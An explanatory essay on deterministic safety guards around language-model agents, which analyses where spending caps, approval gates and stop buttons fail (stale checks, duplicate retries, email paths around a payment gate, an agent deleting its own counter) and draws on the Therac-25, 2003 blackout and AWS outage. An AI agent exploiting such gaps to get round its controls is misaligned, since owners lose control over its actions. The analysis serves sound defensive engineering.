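# Deterministic safety guards around language model agents: when their guarantees hold and when they fail

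## How language model agents act and where the guards sit

A language model agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and an ordinary program carries them out. Companies use such agents to write software, deal with customers and order supplies. The model's outputs vary, even for the same request, so developers add fixed controls, such as a payment limit, a list of forbidden commands or a button that ends the run. A guard is any program outside the model that can allow, block or stop the agent's actions. How much a guard can guarantee depends on where it sits between the model's output and the outside world, and on what else is happening while it runs.

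### From predicted words to tool calls

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then picks one of the four at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

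A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the choice is. The model first produces a raw score u for each word, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(word) = exp(u(word)/τ) / (sum of exp(u/τ) over all words)

At τ = 1 the four words have the probabilities above. At τ = 0.5 the leading word's probability rises to 0.59 and the last word's falls to 0.02. At τ = 0.1 the leading word's probability is 0.95. A low temperature makes odd outputs rarer but still possible. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that model services return varying outputs even at temperature zero.

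An error that is rare at each step becomes likely over enough steps. Suppose the model has a one in a thousand chance at each step of proposing a payment its owner would refuse. Over a thousand independent steps, the chance of at least one such proposal is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. Training a better model lowers the error rate per step, but a rule outside the model, if it works, blocks such payments however often the model proposes them.

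Jurafsky and Martin define an agent as a model that can act by calling other programs, such as a search engine, a calendar or a supplier's ordering system. The model can generate the names of available actions as well as ordinary text, but it still works by predicting one token after another. It therefore produces a request to pay a supplier by weighted random sampling, just as it produces a sentence about the weather.

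The harness turns that request into a payment. It is the program around the model that sends input to the model, runs the tools it calls and applies the guards. A tool call is the model's request for the harness to carry out an action. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarises this division as "Agent = Model + Harness". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."

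The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, with a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. A single task can take hundreds of calls, and the loop ends when a reply contains none. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one round from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The call contains the tool's name (a command shell), a command that prints a file, the folder to run it in and an ID number. The result has the text of the file and the same ID number.

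The text returned after an action is the model's only information about what happened. If the harness reports that a payment failed when it went through, the model has no evidence of the error unless it calls another tool to check.

### One purchase, from proposal to effect

Take a purchasing assistant for a small office. It can search suppliers' catalogues, send emails and pay. Its owner sets a daily cap of 500 euros, requires a person's approval for any payment above 200 euros, and wants a button that stops everything. A programmer might write the rules like this:

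```
before pay(supplier, amount):
    if spent_today + amount > 500:
        block                                  # daily cap
    if amount > 200:
        if ask_person(supplier, amount) != "yes":
            block                              # approval
    allow

after pay(supplier, amount) succeeds:
    spent_today = spent_today + amount

before any tool call or model request:
    if stop_pressed:
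        end the run                            # stop button
```

The number `spent_today` goes back to zero at midnight. Nothing in these lines is random, and none of them involves a language model.

The owner has to supply the cap on purchases, because the budgets built into harnesses usually don't cover them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a budget setting that limits what the user pays to run the model, with no limit by default. An assistant could stay within a two-euro budget of this kind while ordering a thousand euros' worth of toner.

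Now an employee asks for toner. After a few searches the model's reply contains a tool call: pay a certain supplier 240 euros. At this point the purchase is a line of text in the harness's memory, and deleting it would cost nothing. From there it travels along a short path:

```
tool call -> filter -> gate -> tool runs -> effect -> result returns to the model
             (the kill switch can act anywhere along this line)
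```

A filter is a guard that accepts or rejects text or commands by fixed patterns, so it can reject harmless text that has the same form as harmful text. The assistant above has no filter, though its owner might add one that rejects any outgoing email containing something that looks like a card number. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a guard that inspects tool calls before they run, starting with a filter of 22 patterns for threats such as destructive database commands and paths to password files. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite that the researchers built themselves. It also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, all of them ordinary database queries that joined two conditions with "or", which one of the patterns treats as a sign of attack.

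A gate is a guard that decides on one proposed action before it takes effect, by rule or by asking a person. The cap and the approval rule are both gates. For the toner, the cap compares `spent_today + 240` with 500 and allows the payment if the total is within the limit. The approval rule then waits for a person to answer. In the system that Yuan and colleagues built, the agent runs no tools and sends no requests to the model during the wait, and the software checks for an answer every two seconds for up to five minutes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions by the builder of one desktop harness, reports that four of the five harnesses whose approval requests Joshi examined wait without a time limit. An answer may then arrive hours after the request, when the facts that the gate checked beforehand no longer hold (a stale check).

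If the gate blocks the payment, the run continues. In Anthropic's harness, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach.

If the person says yes, the payment tool contacts the payment service, which accepts the payment within a second or so. An effect is a change outside the agent that the tool can no longer withdraw on its own. A payment becomes an effect when the service accepts it, because getting the money back then takes the supplier's cooperation. An email becomes one when the mail server accepts it. A filter or gate must act before the effect occurs to prevent it. Even a complete log of the agent's actions is not a guard, because it doesn't stop any of them before they take effect.

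The third kind of guard, the kill switch, ends a run, or an agent's authority to act, on command. It is less tied to one place on the path than the other guards. Joshi requires that once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no further request goes to the model. The harness must also withdraw any open approval request, so that a late click on "Allow" does nothing. To meet this standard, the harness must check the stop flag before each tool starts, because checking only once per round of the loop can let a tool start after the stop. Pressing the button while the toner purchase is waiting for approval cancels it, but pressing it after the order has been placed does not.

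All of this holds only for actions that take the path in the diagram. Yuan and colleagues state that their guard does not cover calls made outside the software it is attached to. Codex confines the commands its own shell tool runs, but third-party tools need their own protection. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so the developer's program usually receives the call only after it has finished.

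### Why the steps do not come one at a time

For practical reasons, real harnesses depart from the sequence readers will probably picture from the pseudocode, in which one payment runs from top to bottom before the next begins.

Speed is one. A model can put several tool calls into one reply, and running them side by side saves waiting. The danger is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that nothing controls. The textbook case is two programs that update one counter. Let the counter be `spent_today`, standing at 100 euros, and let program A record a payment of 50 while program B records one of 30. To add to a number, a program reads it, does the sum and writes the answer back. The two programs can interleave like this:

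```
A reads spent_today       100
B reads spent_today       100
A writes 100 + 50         150
B writes 100 + 30         130
```

The office has spent 180 euros, but the counter reads 130. Each program added correctly. The total would have been right if A had finished before B began, and it may well come out right in a thousand test runs before the programs overlap in this way.

OpenHands, a toolkit for building agents, runs tools one at a time unless the developer raises a limit, and it warns that doing so can cause race conditions among tools that share data. Anthropic's harness runs read-only tools in parallel and tools that change something in sequence. It also runs tools that a developer adds, such as the payment tool, in sequence unless the developer has labelled them read-only. That default is sensible, but it only orders calls within one loop. The cap has to hold across all loops,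 including when two employees each run a copy of the assistant at the same time and when one agent hands parts of its job to helper agents that work in parallel.

Model providers sometimes stop responding, drop connections or reject requests when they are busy. If one request in a hundred fails and a task needs a hundred of them, a harness that stopped at the first failure would finish only about 37 percent of its tasks (0.99^100), so harnesses retry. Joshi's harness waits about half a second after a failure and lengthens later pauses to about 32 seconds. More than one layer of a program can also retry without anyone having planned the total number of requests. In Joshi's harness, one layer tries three times in each of six rounds run by another layer, which led to 18 requests for a single answer during an overload.

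Repeating a request to a model costs a little money, but repeating one to a payment service could mean paying twice. If the connection drops after the harness sends the first request, the harness cannot determine whether the payment happened.

Crashes, restarts and closed laptops can also interrupt long runs. Starting over would lose hours of work and might repeat purchases, so harnesses keep a log and resume from it. Joshi recommends logging each action with outside consequences before its tool starts. After a crash, the harness may then find a payment in the log that was started but has no recorded result. The catalogue suggests telling the model "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which leaves the check to the model.

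### The question

Builders make strong claims for their fixed rules. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users attach hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set points, which Anthropic advertises as "deterministic control". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* lists hooks under "deterministic execution guarantees". This confidence has a solid basis. Anthropic notes that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so nothing written in a prompt changes what the harness allows. Even if someone tricks the model into paying a fraudster, the harness still checks the tool call against the same rules.

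*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, gives a more cautious reading. It finds that checking an agent's actions as it runs is the most mature way to enforce rules on it, but that the guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They therefore don't cover an agent's total spending over a day.

Writing the rules as fixed code is not enough to show that the result is guaranteed. The assistant's owner can read the pseudocode, find every line correct, and still not know whether the assistant can spend more than 500 euros in a day or send an order after someone has pressed the button.

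## What "deterministic" means and what the guarantee assumes

A developer who calls a guard deterministic may be making any of three claims. The first is repeatable verdicts, which means that the guard returns the same verdict whenever it gets the same inputs. The second is repeatable runs, which means that the agent takes the same steps when it is started again with the same request. The third, and the one that matters to the purchasing assistant's owner, is enforcement, which means that no forbidden effect occurs in the outside world, whatever the model proposes.

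*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an exact definition of enforcement for a gate that receives a stream of proposed actions and decides which to allow. The gate is sound if, for every possible stream, the actions that take effect obey the rule. This definition contains no probabilities, so it applies whether the stream comes from a careful model, a faulty one or a thief. A gate that blocks everything is also sound, so Ray adds a second requirement, transparency, which means that if the proposed actions already obey the rule, the gate must let them all through unchanged.

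Suppose we replace the assistant's model with a program that rolls dice to choose a supplier and an amount, calls the payment tool and then rolls again. Its payments vary from day to day, but if the cap works, they never total more than 500 euros in a day. Now suppose we replace the model with a fixed script instead. Every morning the script puts four payments of 150 euros into one reply, and the harness always checks all four before it runs any of them. Each check compares 0 + 150 with 500 and passes, so the office spends 600 euros and breaks the cap in the same way every day.

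Repeatable runs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for enforcement, and a random model does not by itself defeat a guard. Khan (2026) tested a real example, Temporal, in *Stop Means Stop*. Temporal records a program's progress and is designed to let it resume after a crash without rerunning completed steps, but it doesn't hold back other actions while one action waits for a person's approval.

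Repeatable verdicts are neither sufficient nor necessary for enforcement. A gate that allows every payment gives repeatable verdicts but doesn't enforce the cap. Spending would still stay within 500 euros if a gate applied the cap and then refused half of the remaining payments at random. Repeatable verdicts are useful in practice because they keep tests valid. If the gate blocked a payment in yesterday's test, it will block the same payment today, provided that all its inputs are the same.

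### Why a model varies at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee repeatable runs, even though the software then always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. In September 2025 Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

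The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a computer calculates 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ from left to right, rounding removes the 0.1 and the answer is 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, the answer is 0.1. A model's score for each token comes from very long sums that are subject to the same rounding.

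Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the server's programs split up those sums, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of the scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that change can affect which one the model picks. The model then continues from different text, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

The server produces exactly the same outputs when given exactly the same set of requests. But each customer controls only one request in the batch, so the result looks random to the customer. Thinking Machines rejects the popular explanation that this is a race condition between parallel processors, because the programs that compute a model's answer normally avoid operations that depend on which processor finishes first.

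Such switches are rare at any one step. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) ran five open models at temperature zero with and without other requests in the batch, and the chosen token changed at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) counted 62 changes in 32,640 steps of a small model, all at steps where the top two tokens had almost equal scores. These small chances add up over a whole answer. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave a fine-tuned version of the model 256 maths questions, 53.8 percent of its answers differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32.

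They also found that the variation can disappear at some text lengths. One model showed none on 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but it did vary on 384-token texts in batches of 8 and 16. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would have concluded that the system was repeatable.

Commercial services can also return different outputs for the same prompt. In October 2026, Suzuki tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, through two services each (*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, 2026). The 70 prompts asked whether the documents for a blood glucose meter met a given requirement, and each was sent five times a day on two days. None of the 14 combinations of model and service gave identical outputs every time for every prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict, for instance from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied".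 Eight of the 14 rejected a temperature setting of zero and four ignored it, so ordinary sampling probably explains much of the variation. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero and still changed its verdict on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service.

Engineers can remove the effect of the batch by fixing the order of the additions, which makes the computation "batch invariant". Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical texts this way. Suzuki tested an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a private server that handled eight requests at a time. The output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts without batch invariance and on none with it, but the batch-invariant run took 18 percent longer. The slowdown has been shrinking. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, report a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic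 modes built into two widely used serving programs. Anyone who runs their own server can now get repeatable model outputs with a modest slowdown, while customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider offers.

An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even if its model is repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other sources of variation, including retrieved documents, timeouts, live databases and the clock. For example, a supplier's price may change between runs even if the model's random numbers are fixed. Repeatable runs are useful because they let an investigator replay an accident or see the effect of a software change, but they don't make the model's proposals any better. If a perfectly repeatable model responds to a certain email by proposing a fraudulent payment, it will do so every time.

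### The hidden inputs of a fixed rule

A guard's decisions can vary for a similar reason, because its owner, like the model's customer, may not know all the inputs. In practice, the daily cap has several inputs besides the two obvious ones, the payment amount and `spent_today`.

The clock is one such input. If the office has spent 400 euros that day, the cap blocks a payment of 240 euros at 23:59 and allows it at 00:01. Two computers whose clocks differ by two minutes will give different results for that payment around midnight every night. In Ray's version of a spending cap, a trusted clock attaches the date to each payment before the gate checks it, so the date is an explicit input like the amount.

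Network look-ups add more inputs. Suppose a supplier quotes 540 dollars and the gate fetches the exchange rate. At 0.92 euros to the dollar, the price is 496.80 euros, which is under the cap, but at 0.93 it is 502.20 euros, which is over. If the exchange-rate service doesn't respond within the gate's time limit, the verdict depends on whether the programmer chose to block or allow the request. A guard's time limit is therefore also an input, and a busy computer can reach it on a request that would pass on a less busy one.

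Rules also change. If the owner lowers the cap to 300 euros and one of two computers misses the update, the two computers will give different verdicts on the same payment. A log that records only "allowed" will not show which version of the rule produced that verdict.

Some guards use a judge, a model that decides a question of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data. This model is the hardest input to keep constant, and a guard that uses one is subject to all the variation described above. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs within each day, but one or two verdicts changed overnight although the model's name hadn't. Claude Haiku 4.5's full output varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and on 2 through Amazon's. Even the batch-invariant server gave different outputs on a different type of graphics processor, so Suzuki recommends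 recording the hardware and the server's settings along with the model.

A developer who records all these inputs and replays them will get the same verdict. The verdict may still be wrong, since a gate that reads a wrong clock will repeat the error on every replay.

### The argument in six premises

For enforcement, the owner needs an argument that runs from facts about the guard to facts about the world. It can rest on six premises:

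1. The rule can be written as a check on the data that the guard reads.
2. The state that the guard checks is the state in which the action takes effect.
3. Every effect passes the guard and waits for its verdict.
4. Each allowed action takes effect at most once.
5. A stop reaches everything that has already started.
6. The model cannot change the guard's rules, records or inputs.

The premises imply that no forbidden effect occurs, whatever the model proposes. If one did occur, the guard must have given a verdict on the first such effect beforehand (premise 3). The guard read the true state of affairs, because nothing relevant changed before the effect (premise 2) and the model had not tampered with the records (premise 6). The check expresses the rule correctly (premise 1), so the verdict was "block". The effect could then only have been a duplicate of an action the guard had allowed once,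 or the remains of something begun before a stop, and premises 4 and 5 rule these out. This argument does not depend on how the model chose its action.

The same reasoning applies to the cap. Let S be what the office has actually spent today and R the figure in `spent_today`. The gate allows a payment of amount a if R + a ≤ 500, but the owner wants S + a ≤ 500. The gate's test ensures this as long as R ≥ S when the payment takes effect. Most ways of breaking the cap either let S exceed R or let a payment skip the comparison.

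Premise 2 can fail just because time passes between the check and the purchase. Say the assistant has already spent 100 euros. The gate checks a toner order for 240 euros, finds that it would bring the total to 340, and asks a person to approve it. While the order waits, a second copy of the assistant buys paper for 180 euros, which passes the gate's check. The person then approves the toner, and the total reaches 520 euros. Both checks were correct when the gate made them, but the first was out of date by the time the toner order went through.

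A retry can do the same when premise 4 fails. The payment service accepts 240 euros, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the harness sends the request again. If the service pays a second time, the office has spent 480 euros, but the counter has recorded only one success and reads 240. Another order for 240 euros then passes the gate and brings real spending to 720 euros.

Premise 3 can fail in two ways. First, an effect may have a path around the guard. The assistant can send email, so if a supplier accepts orders by email and bills the office later, the assistant can buy things without calling the payment tool. Security engineers call the absence of such paths complete mediation. Khan built a gate that sits outside the agent's software, and whoever installs it has to ensure complete mediation. Second, an effect may happen before the guard has a decision. If the payment goes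 out while the approval request is still on the screen, rejecting the request can't stop it.

A guarantee about stopping needs a separate premise. The stop button can't stop a payment request that the tool has already sent, and a helper agent on another computer keeps running unless its own harness receives the stop. Even if the button is treated as state that must not change between check and effect, checking it again doesn't help once the request has left the harness. Someone has to cancel the request, or the service has to refuse it.

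The model can also damage the guard by accident. If the harness keeps `spent_today` in a file in a folder where the agent can write, and an employee asks the agent to tidy that folder, the agent may delete the file. The count then restarts from zero, and premise 6 fails.

In all these examples, arithmetic is enough to check the rule. But the owner may want the assistant to buy only what the office needs, and comparing numbers can't determine whether the office needs a fourth stapler. A gate can enforce a list of permitted products instead, but this guarantees only that each purchase is on the list, not that the office needs it.

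When a premise fails, a weaker guarantee sometimes still holds. Suppose that up to k payments can be under way at once, none above 200 euros, and that the counter includes every finished payment. When the gate allows the day's last payment, the counter can be missing at most the k − 1 others still under way, so the day's total can exceed the 500-euro cap by at most 200 × (k − 1) euros. With four payments at a time, the total could reach 1,100 euros. An owner needs to know k to decide whether to accept that limit or lower the cap to allow for it.

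Existing theory and engineering each cover some of the premises. Ray's gate decides from the exact history of all past effects, so premise 2 holds by definition, but Ray does not consider delays, retries or the side effects of a block. Khan defines a contract with four clauses: no gated effect occurs during an approval pause, a rejected effect never occurs, each effect occurs at most once after a resumption, and nothing more takes effect once the caller has seen the run stop. These clauses match premises 4 and 5 and the part of premise 3 about waiting. The contract leaves out whether the facts behind a decision are still current, so the office could install a gate that meets all four clauses and still spend 520 euros in the toner example.

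### The reference monitor of 1972

Two of the premises are more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by users with different security clearances. Some of these users could write and run their own programs, and the study assumed that any of them might be hostile. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks a table of permissions every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, with entries such as "read" and "write".

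Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The tamper-proof requirement corresponds to premise 6. Constant invocation is complete mediation, the part of premise 3 that excludes other paths. The size requirement isn't among the six premises because it concerns how anyone could check whether the premises are true.

The study applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer then in use. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but this check was off whenever the operating system acted for the user, so it failed the requirement that the check always be invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The purchasing assistant has a similar problem.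 Its rules take up about a dozen lines, but they work only if the harness calls them, the file system keeps the counter and the payment library doesn't send anything twice. Anderson held that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis. For an agent, that would include every tool that can act without passing the gate.

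The other four premises have no direct counterpart in Anderson's list, probably because of the kind of rule the Air Force had. Military classification already came as labels and clearances, which a program can compare, so premise 1 was largely met. Reading a file also doesn't use up the permission to read it, so a program can read it twice, or two programs can read it at once, without changing the table or breaking a rule. But under a spending cap, each payment the gate allows changes what it may allow next, which makes stale checks and duplicate payments dangerous.

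The Air Force had tested its systems with "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break in, and every attempt known to the panel had succeeded. Anderson argued that a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure, only that its security was unknown. The same objection applies to the test in which Yuan and colleagues' guard blocked all 48 attacks. Anderson asked instead for a proof that a model of the system is secure, and then a demonstration that the real system matches the model.

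## Timing accidents in control software that contained no AI

Anderson's point about failed break-ins also applies to passed tests, which can miss timing faults. Three well-documented accidents involved a radiation machine, a power company's control room and a cloud provider's network, all running fixed code with no language model. The programs would have failed in the same way again if the same inputs had arrived at the same times, but the timing varied and nobody controlled it.

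### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven went into use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from these machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains the software faults behind three of the accidents. The causes of the other three remain uncertain.

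The machine could aim electrons directly at a shallow tumour or convert them into X-rays for a deeper one. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because the cone-shaped filter that evens out the X-rays also absorbs much of their energy. A turntable moved the equipment for each kind of treatment into the beam. The main danger was therefore that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position.

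On 21 March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, prepared a man for 180 rads of electrons on his upper back. (The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200.) She typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct the letter, and pressed the return key until she was back at the bottom of the form. The screen showed "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. Inside the machine, several small programs had been running at once:

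1. A set-up routine read the "x" and looked up the beam settings for X-rays.
2. The routine began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds and included several short waits. It was supposed to look for edits during each wait, but the end of the first wait cleared the flag that turned this check on. The later waits passed without it.
3. Within those 8 seconds the operator reached the bottom of the form, went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom.
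4. Another program read the new entry and turned the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. When the magnets were ready, the set-up routine tested whether the cursor had reached the bottom line. It had, so the routine moved on to the next phase without reading the mode again.

The screen showed an electron treatment, and the turntable was in position for one, but the beam had the settings for X-rays. No part of the software checked whether these matched. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The second of the six premises failed because the routine had prepared the beam for one prescription and the machine fired it under another.

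The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors, so an enormous dose registered as a tiny one. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so they pressed "P" for "proceed", which fired the beam again. The patient died five months later from complications of the overdose.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The centre put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through her keystrokes with her until they got the message again. It appeared only when he typed fast enough, so Hager needed practice to produce it at will. According to Leveson and Turner, an AECL engineer could not reproduce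 the fault until Hager explained how fast to type. AECL's first remedy was a letter asking hospitals to remove the cap of the "cursor up" key and tape the switch open.

The accident at Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987 came from a different fault. The turntable had a third position, in which a lamp and a mirror showed the operator where the beam would fall. No beam was supposed to fire in this position, and one of the machine's programs checked for it. The logic came down to two lines:

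```
each pass of the set-up test:    Class3 = Class3 + 1
each pass of the safety check:   if Class3 is not 0, check the turntable
```

The software checked the turntable only when `Class3` was not zero. Each pass through the set-up test added 1 to `Class3`, but the variable was one byte long and could hold only the numbers 0 to 255. Every 256th pass therefore returned it to 0, and the software skipped the check. The test ran several hundred times while an operator prepared a patient, so a skipped check could easily occur during one treatment. At Yakima, the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, with the turntable still in the lamp position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

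The counter was deterministic. It skipped the check on every 256th pass of every run, and only the timing of the operator's command varied. The third premise failed because an effect occurred without passing the guard. AECL repaired the software by setting `Class3` to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding to it.

An older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault, but it also had separate electrical circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that guarded the rest of the machine. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger traced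 the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the form. The bug that had killed patients in Texas did not harm patients in Chicago because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

The Therac-20's interlocks also hid the fault. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25, and any good record those routines had was partly due to those interlocks. The purchasing assistant's owner could make the same mistake by running the assistant for six months with approvals on, seeing no bad payments, and concluding that the approvals were unnecessary.

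### The alarms of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces its start to the utility FirstEnergy in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy's operators watched their part of the grid through the XA/21, a GE control system that sounded an alarm when important equipment went wrong. An alarm is not a guard, because it blocks nothing, but the operators could act on the grid and depended on the alarms much as a person answering an approval request depends on what the screen shows.

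The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), GE Energy's Mike Unum explained that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The two writes had to occur within milliseconds of each other to cause the failure.

New data piled up behind the stalled alarm program, and the server running it failed at 14:41. A backup server took over as designed, but the alarm program was still stalled when it transferred, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Meanwhile, power lines were touching overgrown trees and shutting off.

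| Time (Eastern) | What happened | What the control room knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives | Operators do not realise that the alarms have stopped |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line shuts off and reconnects automatically | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones at 14:32, and the operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main server and then its backup fail | Automatic pages go to the IT staff, who do not tell the operators |
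| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line shuts off | No alarm |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, and its diagnostics look normal | The alarms are still frozen, and nobody checks them with the operators |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line shuts off | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton shuts off and stays off | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working | Both groups now know of the problem |
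| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line shuts off, and the blackout spreads out of control | |

Most of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting correct data and sending it to neighbouring organisations. The operators could have found the lost lines by checking many separate displays by hand, but they had no reason to, because the failed alarm system showed no alarms, just as it would have if the grid were healthy. FirstEnergy's XA/21 had no alarm for the failure of its own alarms. Several people phoned with accurate warnings, but the operators discounted them because their screens showed otherwise. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that by about 15:46 only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and that even this may have been too late.

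The software's share of the blame is disputed. GE Energy (2004) objected strongly to claims that its software had caused the blackout. NERC, the industry's reliability council, wrote in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the causes lay in decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, and it rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". Both have a point, since the race condition did not cause the overgrown trees or stop the IT staff from alerting the operators. But it did remove the operators' main source of warnings for most of the two hours in which they might have acted.

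### The AWS outage of October 2025

The third accident happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. To connect to a service such as AWS's database DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in a directory called DNS, which returns the network addresses of the machines to contact. AWS changes these entries constantly as it adds machines and replaces broken ones, so it automated the updates.

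AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two parts of this automation. A Planner wrote numbered plans, each listing which machines should serve each name. Three Enactors, running independently in separate locations in case one failed, took the latest plan and applied it to the directory one name at a time. Before starting, an Enactor checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. If another Enactor was updating the same name, the first one waited and tried again.

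On the night of 19 October, one Enactor (A) passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. While A was working through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor (B) quickly applied one of them everywhere.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 23:48 | A checks its plan, which is newer than the last one applied, and falls behind |
| | B applies a much newer plan to every name and starts a clean-up of old plans |
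| 23:48 | A writes its old plan over the newer one for DynamoDB's main regional name |
| | B's clean-up deletes A's plan as out of date, which removes every address under that name |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the DNS entries as the source of the outage |
| 02:25 | Engineers have restored the DNS information |
| 02:40 | The last outdated copies of the entry expire, and customers can connect again |
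| 13:50 | Customers can start new virtual servers normally |
| 14:20 | The disruption ends |

A's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time A wrote to the directory. B's clean-up correctly identified the plan as many generations old but did not allow for an old plan being in use. Deleting the plan left the automation in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair the entry by hand.

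AWS had each Enactor update the directory in a transaction, which either happens completely or not at all, so two Enactors could not leave parts of two plans mixed under the same name. But each Enactor compared plan numbers only once, at the start, outside these transactions.

Repairing the directory took less than three hours, but the disruption lasted fourteen and a half. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its agreements with many of them during the outage and tried to renew them all at once. The renewals took so long that they expired before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to limit incoming work and restart machines. Later, an automatic health check, itself a safety mechanism, made the outage worse by testing new servers before their network settings had reached them. It repeatedly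 removed working equipment from service and put it back, until engineers turned off part of the mechanism at 09:36.

### Rare orderings and shared records

All three systems had long histories of use before they failed. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients, and Unum said that the XA/21 had run for over three million hours without this fault appearing. Such records are weaker evidence of reliability than they sound. If failures come at a constant rate, three million hours without one are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with one failure per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the XA/21. A hundred systems running continuously accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so that rate would mean nearly one failure a year among GE's customers. The fault also needed an unusual combination of events and alarms, which makes it more likely during a disturbance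 than during the uneventful hours that make up most of the record.

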